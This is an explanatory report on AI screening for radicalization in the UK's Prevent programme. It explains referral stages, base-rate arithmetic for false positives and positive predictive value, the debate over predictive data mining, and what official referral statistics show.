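# False positives and community trust when AI screens for radicalization

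## How people are referred for radicalization, and what AI screening changes

Screening for radicalization means searching a large population, most of whom have broken no law, for the few people who may be drawn into terrorism. For the past two decades, governments have mostly relied on teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives to report people they are worried about. The best-known scheme of this kind is Prevent, which the British government began in 2003 as part of its counter-terrorism strategy and which runs in England, Scotland and Wales. More recently, technology companies, schools and state agencies have begun to use software, much of it based on artificial intelligence (AI), to pick out extremist material and the people who post, read or write it.

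Most people whom other people refer for radicalization leave the process early. Rennolds (2026), in *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reported a record 10,293 referrals to Prevent in the year to September 2025. Police found 87% of those referred in 2023–24 unsuitable for the scheme's support panels, according to Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*. David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, wrote that review as interim Independent Prevent Commissioner, after it emerged that two killers had been through the scheme as teenagers. Whether AI would bring in more or fewer people who turn out not to need the scheme depends partly on where in the process it is used, so this section describes the process first.

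### One pupil's path through Prevent

Suppose Leo, a fifteen-year-old at a school in England, has started to praise a mass shooter, and his history teacher finds that he has endorsed a racist conspiracy theory in his homework.

Official advice to the teacher is to "notice, check, share". She has already noticed, so she checks by talking to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. If they are both still worried, they share the concern by sending a referral form to the police. She does not have to be sure, or to work out which ideology Leo holds, if any. The UK government's *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) states a preference for receiving a referral that proves groundless over missing someone who needed support. This means the government has chosen a low threshold and accepts that many referrals will come to nothing.

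A police intelligence unit then compares Leo's details with police records, and a counter-terrorism case officer carries out a "gateway assessment" using a standard set of questions, the Prevent Assessment Framework. The threshold is low here too, since under the guidance Anderson describes, the case goes on to the next stage if there is a reasonable suspicion of a Prevent issue, "however minor". The officer now asks the council, the health service, social workers and the school what they know about Leo, and they have five working days to answer. This can happen before anyone has asked his parents for consent, because the law treats sharing information about a person separately from giving that person support.

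A statutory test applies only at this stage. The police or the council may send Leo's case to a panel only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that he is "vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism". Otherwise, they close the case and may point him towards another service, which is often the place he came from. At least 65% of referrals from schools and colleges went back to education settings, according to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026). If officers suspect a serious or imminent risk of a terrorist offence, they will probably keep the case themselves.

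Suppose Leo's case passes. It goes to a Channel panel, one of 159 in England and Wales according to the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026). Scotland has similar panels under another name. A senior council officer chairs the panel, the police attend, and people from education, health, housing or social work join them depending on the case. These professionals contribute expertise from their own fields and don't need to be experts in terrorism. Under the UK government's *Channel duty guidance*, the panel must decide at its first meeting whether to adopt the case, and it may not postpone the decision or "monitor" Leo in the meantime. Neither Leo nor his parents may attend. If the panel turns the case down, it may not need to contact them, because the government considers that a data protection notice on the Home Office website may be enough.

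If the panel adopts Leo's case, a parent or guardian must be asked for consent because he is under 18. The panel must close the case if it has no consent after three months. Even after a refusal, police can manage someone they still worry about through a separate police-led arrangement, and social services must be involved if the child seems at risk of significant harm.

With consent, the panel makes a plan for Leo. It might include anger management, careers advice, help for his parents or therapy, and the panel must consider sessions with an "intervention provider", a mentor approved by the Home Office who discusses and challenges his ideas. Anderson gives four to six sessions as the normal minimum. The panel closes the case when it thinks his susceptibility has fallen far enough, and reviews it six and twelve months later. Police keep referral data for six years after closure, or longer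 if they have a policing reason, even for people who never reached a panel. A referral does not give Leo a criminal record, and taking part in Channel does not appear on employers' checks.

### What the law asks, and of whom

The duty behind these referrals comes from section 26 of the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*, which requires a "specified authority" to pay "due regard" to keeping people from being drawn into terrorism. Under the *Prevent Duty Guidance* (2025), "due regard" means giving that aim an appropriate amount of weight. The duty falls on the institution, and section 26 does not order a teacher to report a named child. The National Audit Office summarizes the duty more strictly, as a requirement to identify and refer people.

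The duty still has some force. Inspectors look at how institutions carry out Prevent, and the Home Secretary can issue directions to an authority that fails to do so. A teacher deciding whether to refer Leo knows that her school may later have to account for the decision.

The authorities listed in Schedule 6 of the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* include councils, schools, nurseries and other registered childcare, colleges, universities, NHS trusts, prisons, probation services and police forces. The list does not include social media platforms or AI companies as such. Anderson saw no obvious body on which Parliament could place an online version of the duty, although much of what would worry a teacher now happens online.

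The United States federal government gave grants for "countering violent extremism" to police forces, universities and local groups, but imposed no national duty like Britain's. France and Germany set up telephone lines for people worried about a relative. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, a French centre called CAPRI began as a listening service for such families and is now among the organizations experimenting with AI chat tools.

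### Three things a screener might be looking for

British law defines terrorism, roughly, as serious violence or damage, or the threat of it, meant to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. "Radicalization" and "extremism" are less firmly defined.

The UK government's own documents do not settle what radicalization is. Its Channel guidance defines it as the process of subscribing to an extremist ideology, which "can include" support for terrorist violence. Anderson defines it as a process tending towards the use of terrorist violence or support for it. The many people who adopt a hateful ideology but reject violence have radicalized under the government's definition but not under Anderson's.

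Extremism is no easier to define. Since March 2024 the definition for England has been the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to deliberately create a "permissive environment" for others to do either. Anyone who applies it, whether a teacher or a programmer, has to decide what counts as intolerance and how permissive an environment has to be. Extremism is not an element of any criminal offence. In *Prevent and Counter-Extremism in the UK* (2025), a talk in Oxford, Anderson remarked that extremism is not a useful legal concept just because the word exists.

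There is also no profile of a person likely to be radicalized, and the government warns in its Channel guidance that any attempt to derive one can mislead. The factors listed in the guidance include bullying, family tensions, low self-esteem and having been a victim of crime, which would apply to many fifteen-year-olds. Sorting people by ideology has become harder too. *Emerging Extremism Related Threats in the UK* (2025), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, describes the difficulty of applying official frameworks to people who fit no stable ideological category. MPs concluded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Combatting new forms of extremism* that Prevent had become saturated with cases that lacked an ideology. The National Audit Office wants the Home Office to agree a unified view of thresholds, because panels are discussing more borderline cases and may decide them differently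 in different councils.

Much of the confusion comes from running together three targets: holding extreme views, being susceptible to recruitment, and going on to commit violence.

Many people hold extreme views without acting violently on them. Anderson's examples are a believer in the Great Replacement (the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations), a Hindu supremacist, and a Muslim who wants a caliphate restored, any of whom may refuse to harm anyone. Susceptibility to recruitment is closest to what the 2015 Act covers, which is people "vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism". Assessing it means predicting how someone would respond to influence, and a lonely boy with no political views could meet the test. Violence is what the public most wants stopped, and it can occur without extreme views or susceptibility to recruitment. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered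 three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024, had no clear ideology, and police had closed his Prevent case three times.

So whether a referral of Leo is correct depends on what it is meant to identify. His homework may be good evidence that he holds extreme views. It is weaker evidence that a recruiter could win him over, and weaker still that he will hurt someone. Anderson says that only a tiny proportion of those referred will go on to engage in terrorism, and that only hindsight can show who they are.

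### Where the software comes in

The simplest automated method is file matching, which doesn't strictly need AI. A company keeps a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of propaganda videos and images that people have already identified. When a user uploads a file, a program computes its hash and checks it against the list. Some hashes still match after someone crops or compresses the image. The method cannot find new material, and a match doesn't show whether the uploader is a supporter, a journalist or a researcher. In Leo's case, file matching would happen before his teacher became concerned. It might stop a video from reaching him, or block him from posting one, without anyone who could refer him learning his name.

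A content classifier goes further, because it can handle material nobody has seen before. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled as extremist or not, or they give written instructions to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The program scores each new item and flags those above a threshold set by its operator. If a school ran Leo's homework through a classifier, the program would take over the teacher's role of noticing possible concerns. It would pick up extreme views, or text that resembles them. Anderson describes a cruder tool that many schools already use in this role, filtering software that raises an alert when a pupil searches for certain keywords, such as the name of a terrorist group. A pupil doing set reading on terrorism could also trigger it.

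User scoring rates people rather than individual items of content. A program combines what someone posts, searches for and reads, and perhaps whom they talk to, into a score for how likely they are to become an extremist or attacker. Millar (2026), writing about AI in the prevention of violent extremism, thinks such behavioural signals, used responsibly, may help practitioners step in before violence. He also warns that mass surveillance of behaviour is not neutral, even when its purpose is prevention rather than prosecution.

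A score of this kind could be used at two different points in Leo's case. It could pick him out from everyone else, in place of the teacher, or it could help the police assess him after she has referred him. Anderson's team heard that officers on Prevent cases often search the internet by hand with rudimentary tools, and he thought it well worth exploring a central body that would gather openly available intelligence, using AI among other methods. The second use is much narrower, because the program would run on some thousands of people someone has already worried about rather than on a whole population.

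The last step, passing a name to people who can act, is technically very simple. Until then, a flag on a platform may lead only to a deleted post or a closed account. Once a company gives Leo's name to the police, or a software alert reaches his safeguarding lead, the flag has the same effect as a referral. Anderson suggested examining whether serious and repeated breaches of platforms' rules could feed into Prevent, and the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) mentions tests of new ways to spot people online.

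A machine flag most obviously lacks the "check" in "notice, check, share". Leo's teacher can ask him what he meant, and the safeguarding lead may know that his parents are separating or that he says outrageous things to anyone who will listen. Software provides none of this context unless someone adds it afterwards, and how well they do that depends on how many alerts they have to review. However, Anderson points out that most of the online behaviour that would justify a referral probably takes place at home or on personal devices, where the teacher will never see it. Software could detect some of those cases, but it would have to monitor a great many other people to do so.

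### Counting right and wrong flags

Comparing a teacher with a program takes a few terms from medical testing. Any screening decision has four possible outcomes:

| | Really is what the screening looks for | Really is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged or referred** | True positive | False positive |
| **Left alone** | False negative | True negative |

A false positive is a person or item that screening flags but isn't meant to find. A false negative is a real case that screening misses.

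The base rate is the share of people screened who belong in the left-hand column, whatever their test results. It depends on what the screening is meant to find, because far more people hold extreme views than commit attacks.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag (true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives). Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The British government accepts this trade-off when it prefers groundless referrals to missed ones.

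Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real cases, or true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives. It is the figure that matters most to someone who has just received a flag on Leo. It depends on the base rate as well as the test, so the same program can have a good value in one population and a very poor one in another.

To calculate any of these figures, someone must know independently which column each case belongs in. This knowledge is called the ground truth, and its availability varies widely. It is easy to get for file matching, because two files either show the same video or they do not. For a content classifier, it is usually the opinions of the people who labelled the examples, who will sometimes disagree because there is no agreed test of extremism. Whether someone goes on to commit violence becomes known only years later, if at all.

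There may never be evidence to show whether someone judged susceptible to radicalization really was. If Leo sees a mentor for six months and never harms anyone, perhaps the mentoring worked, or perhaps he was never going to harm anyone. Anderson calls Prevent's successes unknowable for this reason, and the same uncertainty makes its false positives hard to identify.

Police decisions to close cases are human judgements made on limited information, so the 87% of people who never reached a panel can't be treated as a false positive rate. Police pointed a majority of those people towards other services, so many may have needed some help. A few closed cases, including Rudakubana's, were false negatives.

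## The arithmetic of searching for rare people

Nobody knows what share of Prevent's referrals are false positives, so invented numbers are the easiest way to show the effect of searching for very rare people. Suppose a program screens 10 million young users of a social media platform, and 100 of them will one day carry out an attack. That is probably far too many, since the science writer Tom Chivers, in UnHerd's *Why Prevent will never work* (2021), counted only four terrorist attacks in Britain in two years.

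Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 future attackers and misses ten. Its specificity is 99%, so it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,900 users who will never attack anyone, or about 100,000 people. An officer who opens a flag at random has a less than 0.1% chance of finding a future attacker.

### What a flag is worth

To get the positive predictive value for any screening program, start with the base rate and multiply it by the sensitivity. This gives true positives as a share of everyone screened. Then take the share of people who are not targets and multiply it by the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. This gives the false positives. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true positives divided by the two added together. Writing *b* for the base rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

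PPV = (*b* × *Se*) ÷ [*b* × *Se* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In the example, *b* is 1 in 100,000, so the true positives are 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009 of everyone screened. The false positives are 0.99999 × 0.01, or nearly 0.01. The PPV is therefore 0.09%.

With a target this rare, almost everything depends on the specificity. A perfect sensitivity of 100% would find ten more attackers, but the PPV would only creep up to 0.10%. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would cut the false positives to about 1,000 and lift the PPV to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.9991%, or one mistake for every 110,000 harmless people. (The measured accuracy of real tools comes later.)

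Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. Almost nobody is an attacker, so a developer can run the program on a large ordinary population and count nearly every flag as an error. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a blog post about government scanning of messages, proposes a similar test. The government would count how many real messages the program flags, without recording any, and then run it on messages already known to be criminal. The second step is much harder for terrorism because there are few known cases to test on.

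### Adding a human reviewer

Suppose human reviewers check each flag before anyone acts on it, and they keep the flag on 80% of the real attackers they see and clear 95% of the other people they review.

| Program's specificity | Flagged: attackers | Flagged: others | Correct | Left after review: attackers | Left after review: others | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 72 | about 5,000 | 1.4% |
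| 99.99% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 72 | about 50 | 59% |

The review keeps 80% of the attackers flagged by the program and 5% of the other people flagged, so it improves the ratio of attackers to others by a factor of 16 in both rows. That is enough to make a good program usable, but not a poor one. The review also loses 18 attackers the program had found, so the two stages together miss 28 of the 100.

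The sixteenfold gain requires the reviewer's errors to be independent of the machine's, meaning that the reviewer is as good at clearing people the program has wrongly flagged as at clearing anyone else. There is reason to doubt this, because the wrongly flagged are the young people whose posts look most like an attacker's. A reviewer who reads the same posts may be misled by the same violent lyrics and bad jokes. If reviewers clear only half of the false positives, 50,000 harmless people remain in the first row, and 0.14% of the flags are correct rather than 1.4%.

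Reviewers may also trust the machine too much. Matt Austern, a reader who commented on the Princeton CITP post, pointed out that people who believe a label is accurate will tend to find evidence for it. They would then record false positives as true positives, which would make the program's error rate look lower than it is. A later section covers the evidence on how well reviewers correct machines in practice.

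### Looking for sympathizers instead

The easiest way to improve the PPV is to look for something more common. Suppose the same program, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, looks for sympathy with extremism, which 1 in 100 young people have. It now flags 90,000 sympathizers and 99,000 others, so about 48% of its flags are correct. This PPV is more than 500 times higher than before, although the software is no more accurate.

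Hardly any of these people will be violent. Even if all 100 future attackers are sympathizers and the program catches 90 of them, they are 90 of the 189,000 people flagged, or one in 2,100. A company could honestly advertise that nearly half of its flags correctly identify sympathizers, but a police officer who took a flag as a warning of violence would almost always be wrong.

### Moving the threshold

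So far the program's threshold has been fixed. Chivers uses the blood test for prostate cancer to show what happens when a threshold changes. The normal threshold is three nanograms of a certain protein per millilitre, and about 15% of men who have the cancer fall below it. A lower threshold would miss fewer cancers but alarm more healthy men, some of whom would have harmful treatment they did not need.

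The table shows how four settings of one imaginary program might perform on the 10 million users. The last column gives the number of extra people wrongly flagged for each extra attacker caught, compared with the row above. The top row is compared with flagging nobody.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Attackers missed | Others flagged | Extra false positives per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
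| Very high | 20% | 99.99% | 80 | 1,000 | 50 |
| High | 50% | 99.9% | 50 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 10 | 100,000 | 2,250 |
| Low | 99% | 90% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Screening can find the first attackers while flagging relatively few innocent people, but finding the last ones means flagging vastly more. So a missed attacker doesn't by itself show that the threshold was too high. At any tolerable threshold some attackers will get through, and as Chivers says, many of them will turn out to have been known to the authorities.

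The number of innocent people investigated for each attacker caught depends on how different attackers look from everyone else. In *Dataveillance and the False-Positive Paradox*, Parra-Arnau and Castelluccia tried several made-up pairs of profiles on a population the size of France's with 7,000 terrorists in it. In one of the more favourable pairs, 97% of terrorists and only 1% of innocent people showed a telltale behaviour. To catch three-quarters of the terrorists, the state would still have to investigate 546,433 people, or about 100 for each terrorist found.

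### The argument in print

Critics of counter-terrorism software have used this arithmetic for about two decades, although they don't all draw the same conclusion from it.

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave one of the best-known versions of this calculation in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). Predictive data mining means searching large databases for patterns that might reveal a terrorist nobody yet suspects. At 99% accuracy, they noted, a search of 300 million Americans would flag about three million. Investigating them all would be unaffordable and would take officers away from genuine leads.

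They also objected that there is very little data to learn from. Card companies build their fraud models on many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each is planned differently. So the 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity in the example may not be achievable.

Jonas and Harper's test case was a list that Hank Asher, who owned a data company, drew up in the days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Asher searched for people in America with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion, and ended up with 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attack and how.

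The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), written by a committee of engineers, statisticians, lawyers and police, reached a similar conclusion. It called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee reasoned that if nobody can say in advance what a threatening pattern looks like, a program can only search for unusual behaviour, which is mostly harmless. The false leads would overwhelm any reasonable number of investigators. The committee also stressed the lack of ground truth. A bank can phone its customer to find out whether a payment was fraudulent, but there is rarely an equivalent check for terrorism.

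The committee still thought analysts could usefully search for patterns seen before past attacks, provided that the results only suggested where to look further and that nobody was arrested, searched or denied a right based on them alone. Its "neither feasible" verdict dates from 2008, and software has become much better at reading text since then. Better software can raise the sensitivity and specificity in the formula, but it can't raise the base rate or supply more attackers to test on.

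Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the literature and concluded that algorithms don't work for detecting terrorism. Besides false positives, he worried that such systems reinforce their own mistakes as they learn. He offers the number in his title as a potential figure, so it should not be quoted as a constant. The worked example gives about 1,100 false positives for every attacker found at 99% specificity, and about 11 at 99.99%. At 99% specificity, the ratio would reach 100,000 only if attackers were as rare as one in 10 million.

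### When the replies succeed

The fullest reply to Jonas and Harper came a month later from Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) told a US Senate committee that he accepted the basic arithmetic, and he gave his own version, in which a 99.9% accurate program flags about 300,000 innocent Americans and 2,997 terrorists. But he disputed that anyone would build a system in which one program makes a single yes-or-no decision about everybody. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, had already complained that most technical critiques rest on simplistic assumptions of this sort.

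Whether these replies work depends on what a mistake costs, which the PPV leaves out. Suppose that a full investigation costs £20,000, counting both police time and the harm to an innocent person. Suppose an attack costs society £20 million, and that investigating a real attacker prevents the attack half the time. Finding an attacker is then worth £10 million on average. Investigating a flag is worthwhile if

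PPV × chance of prevention × cost of an attack > cost of an investigation

and with these numbers the PPV has to exceed 0.2%, or one flag in 500. The figures are invented, and someone who values the harms differently will get a different break-even point. But any argument about whether there are "too many" false positives needs some figures like these.

The program with 99% specificity fails this test because investigating all its flags costs £2 billion and brings benefits of £900 million. The program with 99.99% specificity passes easily, costing £22 million for the same benefits, even though 92% of its flags are wrong. So critics cannot rule out a program just by showing that most of its flags would be false.

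Taipale's main suggestion was to start with a group in which terrorists are more common than in the general population. Jonas and Harper partly concede this, since they make an exception for data already known to contain a high proportion of terrorist information. The program could, for example, screen 10,000 people whom someone has already reported, which is roughly Prevent's yearly intake. If 50 of the 100 future attackers were among them, it would flag 45 attackers and about 100 others, so 31% of its flags would be correct. If only five attackers were among them, about 4% would be correct, which is still well above the bar.

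I would not lean on the 31%, though.

The people in this group already look suspicious to somebody, so the program would probably make more mistakes about them than about ordinary users. With a specificity of 90%, only about 4% of the flags would be correct, even if the group included 50 attackers. The program also can't find attackers nobody reported.

Taipale measures the benefit of pre-selection by "lift", which is how many times more common the target is in the chosen group than in the whole population. Asher's list did very well by that measure. It had five hijackers in 1,200 names, against 19 in a country of 300 million, which is a lift of about 66,000. Only 0.4% of the names were correct, but under the figures above that would have been enough to make the list worth investigating if Asher could have produced it before the attack. His use of hindsight is therefore a stronger objection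 to the list than the 99% of names that were wrong.

Instead of flagging everyone above a threshold, a program can rank people by score so that investigators start at the top. In the threshold table, the 1,020 people with the highest scores include 20 attackers, or 2%. The next 9,030 include 30, or 0.3%, so they are worth investigating too. The 90,040 after them include only 40, or 0.04%, so investigators should stop before reaching this group. Ranking works when the attackers are concentrated near the top. The stopping point is still a threshold, and half of the attackers score below it.

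Schneier explains in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that card companies can live with false alarms because each one requires only a phone call. Suppose a quick review costs £100 and performs as well as the one described earlier. Reviewing all the flags from the 99% program costs £10 million, and investigating the 5,072 people who remain flagged costs another £101 million. The benefits are £720 million, so the program now passes the cost-benefit test that it failed without the review. If the reviewers clear only half of the false positives, however, the investigations cost £1 billion and the program fails again.

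An easy follow-up check makes frequent false alarms acceptable only if it settles whether the suspicion was right. Taipale cites a 1971 case in which a court accepted a profile for spotting aircraft hijackers, even though only 6% of the people picked out for a search were armed. A search shows within minutes whether a passenger has a gun, but no conversation with a fifteen-year-old can show whether he will attack someone in three years. *Rare Events* (2009), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, says that frequent false alarms may be reasonable if they only trigger the use of better tools, but that the error rates of those tools should be specified as well.

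Most of the evidence that several stages work together comes from models. Jensen's *Information Awareness* describes a simulation in which a more realistic design could substantially improve accuracy and privacy. Taipale cites another with virtually no false negatives, because investigators found missed suspects through their links to known ones. Following links should work better for finding an organized cell than a teenager acting alone. Taipale acknowledged that real systems needed more research, and a year later the National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the government's existing programmes.

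The Princeton CITP post argues that listening to ten innocent conversations is a good trade if the eleventh lets police stop a serious crime. This is correct but incomplete. In the example, investigating every flag from the 99% program becomes worthwhile once an attack costs more than about £44 million. But above £4 billion, the same reasoning justifies investigating all 10 million users without any program. Anyone who relies on this argument has to say how large the loss is and how likely an investigation is to prevent it.

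The 99% program produces about ten times as many flags as Prevent received referrals in its record year, and a police force can't quickly hire enough investigators to check them all. According to the political scientist John Mueller in the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the FBI's director ordered agents after September 11 to follow up every terrorism lead, instead of sorting the serious from the silly as they had before. Mueller thinks the result was a "fantastic number of false positives".

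Screening can also harm people who are never flagged. In the cheap-review example, the benefits of the investigations exceed their costs by about £609 million, or about £61 for each of the 10 million users. If being watched makes the average user give up lawful reading, conversation or help worth more than that, the scheme does more harm than good.

A professor named Thall, quoted in The Wall Street Journal, asked what critics of these algorithms would do instead. Jonas and Harper's alternative was to follow the leads that investigators already have. Two of the September 11 hijackers were known suspects living in the United States, one of them listed in the San Diego phone book. The FBI assigned the search for one of the two to a single agent as a routine job.

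## What official referral records show

Prevent referrals are the kind of leads that Jonas and Harper preferred, because each one comes from somebody with a reason to worry about a particular person. According to Home Office figures for England and Wales, fewer than one in ten referrals ends with someone accepting support.

### From referral to accepted support

In the year to March 2025, police received 8,778 referrals about 8,517 people, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). Police closed 6,999 referrals (80%) without sending them to a Channel panel, and 52 were still open when officials extracted the data. Panels discussed the other 1,727 and adopted 1,472 as cases, or 17% of all referrals.

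People whose cases are adopted can still refuse support. Of the 1,472 people with adopted cases, 767 consented to support, 616 did not, and the consent field was blank for the other 89. So 8.7% of referrals ended in accepted support, or 9.8% if everyone with a blank field consented.

The next set of figures, for the year to September 2025, looks similar. That year's record 10,293 referrals were 39% more than in the previous 12 months, as STV News reported in *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. Panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, and 56% of those adopted consented, according to ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals*. That makes about 1,010 people, or just under 10% of referrals. (The two periods share six months, so they are not independent of each other.)

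| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 6,922 | 8,778 | 10,293 |
| Discussed by a panel | 893 (13%) | 1,727 (20%) | 2,159 (21%) |
| Adopted by a panel | no comparable figure | 1,472 (17%) | 1,810 (18%) |
| Adopted, with consent | 512 (7%) | 767 (9%) | about 1,010 (10%) |

The published adoption rate rose from 7% to 17% in a single year, mostly because officials changed how they count adoptions, so the rise overstates any improvement in targeting. The Home Office's *User guide* (2024) to the statistics sets out the old rule, which counted people as "not adopted" if a panel wanted to adopt them but they refused consent. Officials now count an adoption when the panel makes its decision. Under something close to the old rule, the rate for the year to March 2025 would be 9% or 10%, compared with an average of 9% over the previous nine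 years.

The Home Office warns readers not to compare the two rates, but reports of the figures don't always include the warning. Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge* reported that the share of referrals taken on had nearly doubled, to 18%, in the year to September 2025. Half of the earlier year in that comparison falls before the change, so some of the increase is probably an artefact of it.

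The rise in panel discussions, from 13% of referrals to 20%, is real, because the new rule doesn't affect it. Police may have been receiving better referrals, and they may also have been sending panels cases they would have closed a year earlier. The share of discussed cases that ended in consent fell from 57% to between 44% and 50%, which fits the second explanation a little better.

### What happened after Southport

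Referrals rise when terrorism is in the news. In August 2024, just after the Southport murders, police received 66% more referrals than in August 2023. They received 1,933 referrals between October and December 2024, then 3,287 between January and March 2025, when the killer's case came to court. The Home Office cautions that the timing doesn't prove what caused the increases. But the number of people at risk is very unlikely to have grown by 70% in three months, so people were probably reporting concerns they wouldn't have reported before.

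The share of referrals ending in accepted support was 9.6% in both quarters. It should have dropped if referrals had followed the pattern in the previous section's invented threshold table, where a lower threshold brought in many more false positives for each extra attacker.

One explanation is that the extra referrals were about as good as the earlier ones, which would mean that teachers and others had not been reporting many worrying cases. The other is that police and panels lowered their own thresholds at the same time. The Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025), an internal review that followed Southport, offers some support for the second explanation. It found that many of the people who work on Prevent cases had become "more risk averse" and less confident, particularly about cases with no clear ideology. The review relied on 17 focus groups of around eight to ten people,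 so it can't measure how many decisions this changed.

### Who reports whom

Children aged 11 to 15 are the largest group, with 36% of referrals and 39% of adoptions in the year to March 2025. That is partly because school staff, who have a duty to look for signs of radicalization, see them five days a week. Children's share of referrals fell from 47% to 39% in 2020–21, when the pandemic closed schools, and was back at 50% a year later, according to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Children referred to the Prevent programme* (2026). It seems unlikely that children were at less risk from extremists during the closures, since they were still online at home.

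Education accounted for 36% of referrals and the police for 30%. Total referrals rose by 27% from the year before. Councils made 54% more, but friends and family made 7% fewer and other members of the community 25% fewer. These last two groups, who probably know most about a person's private life, together supplied only 40 of the 1,383 adopted cases with a recorded answer on consent.

The type of concern makes a large difference to what happens next:

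| Concern, year to March 2025 | Referrals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |
| No ideology, but other susceptibility | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass attacks | 469 | 126 | 27% |
| Several ideologies, none dominant | 424 | 104 | 25% |

A referral's label depends partly on its outcome, so the table doesn't show that teachers should stop sending the kinds of cases in the first two rows, which make up 56% of referrals. The referrer supplies the label, and officers may revise it if the case goes further. For example, a boy's case keeps his teacher's label if police close it within days. If they spend two months on it, they may discover that he admires a neo-Nazi group and move his case to a row with a higher adoption rate.

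The ethnicity figures are much weaker. Rights & Security International's *New Prevent data is clearer* criticized the Home Office for publishing nothing on race or religion for 2023–24. A year later, officials published data on ethnicity but not religion, and 52% of referrals had no ethnicity recorded. Among the rest, 65% were White, 19% Asian, 8% Black and 8% other. Because so many records lack this information, the true Asian share could in principle be anything from 9% to 61%.

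Adoption rates are a rough test of bias among referrers. If referrers report Asian and Black people on weaker grounds, police and panels should reject a larger share of those referrals. Among referrals with a recorded ethnicity, panels adopted 22% of those for White people, 17% for Asian people and 14% for Black people. These rates are consistent with over-reporting but are far from proof of it, because officers record ethnicity more often for cases that progress, and police and panels may also be biased.

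The Home Office review suggests a bias in the other direction. Participants in its focus groups said that frontline staff were less sure how to recognize Islamist extremism and feared seeming Islamophobic, so staff may wait for stronger evidence before referring someone. That should raise the adoption rate for Islamist concerns, but it is lower than the rate for extreme right-wing ones. Differences between the cases could explain this, so the rates neither confirm nor rule out bias in either direction.

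About a third of referrals (34%) mention at least one mental health condition or form of neurodivergence. Autism is the most common, at 14%, though more than a third of those entries are unconfirmed. A blank can mean that nobody had a concern or that nobody recorded one. For children, autism makes up 16% of entries, compared with an estimated 3% of schoolchildren. The Children's Commissioner for England treats this gap cautiously because the data are poor, and offers two explanations that would call for opposite responses. Autistic children may be easier for extremists to draw in, or adults may misread how they behave.

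Mental illness also affects referral decisions in ways that don't appear in the totals. Some staff told the Home Office review that a person's mental illness had led them to delay a referral or not make one. Others reportedly referred people to Prevent to get them a mental health assessment sooner, because under NHS guidance a Channel patient who needs care must be seen within a week.

### Children sent back to school

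The Children's Commissioner used her legal powers to obtain unpublished data on the 4,715 child referrals made in the year to March 2025. Police closed 79% of them before a panel discussion, and panels adopted 18%. In 71% of the referrals, the child had no clear ideology, a category in which she includes fascination with violence and mixed ideologies. Police closed 86% of these cases before a panel, compared with 60% where the ideology was clear.

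At least 65% of education referrals went back to education settings, and panels had never discussed 93% of these. The Commissioner calls this a "merry-go-round of referral and inaction". One school safeguarding officer referred the same child four times. A panel discussed the child once, and nobody explained why the other three referrals had failed.

"Sent back" may sometimes overstate what happened. Officers can record only one destination for each case, even if they contact several services. Some also record a case as "signposted" when they have only told the referrer to get in touch again if the worry returns. So the 65% doesn't show whether anyone else helped these children.

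The Commissioner also counted repeat referrals, which are the closest thing in the records to a follow-up. Of about 12,400 children referred over nine years, 9% were referred again at least once and 187 at least twice. The 9% doesn't measure the share of closures that were mistakes, because two agencies may report the same incident, a child referred last month has had little time to be referred again, and a second referral doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.

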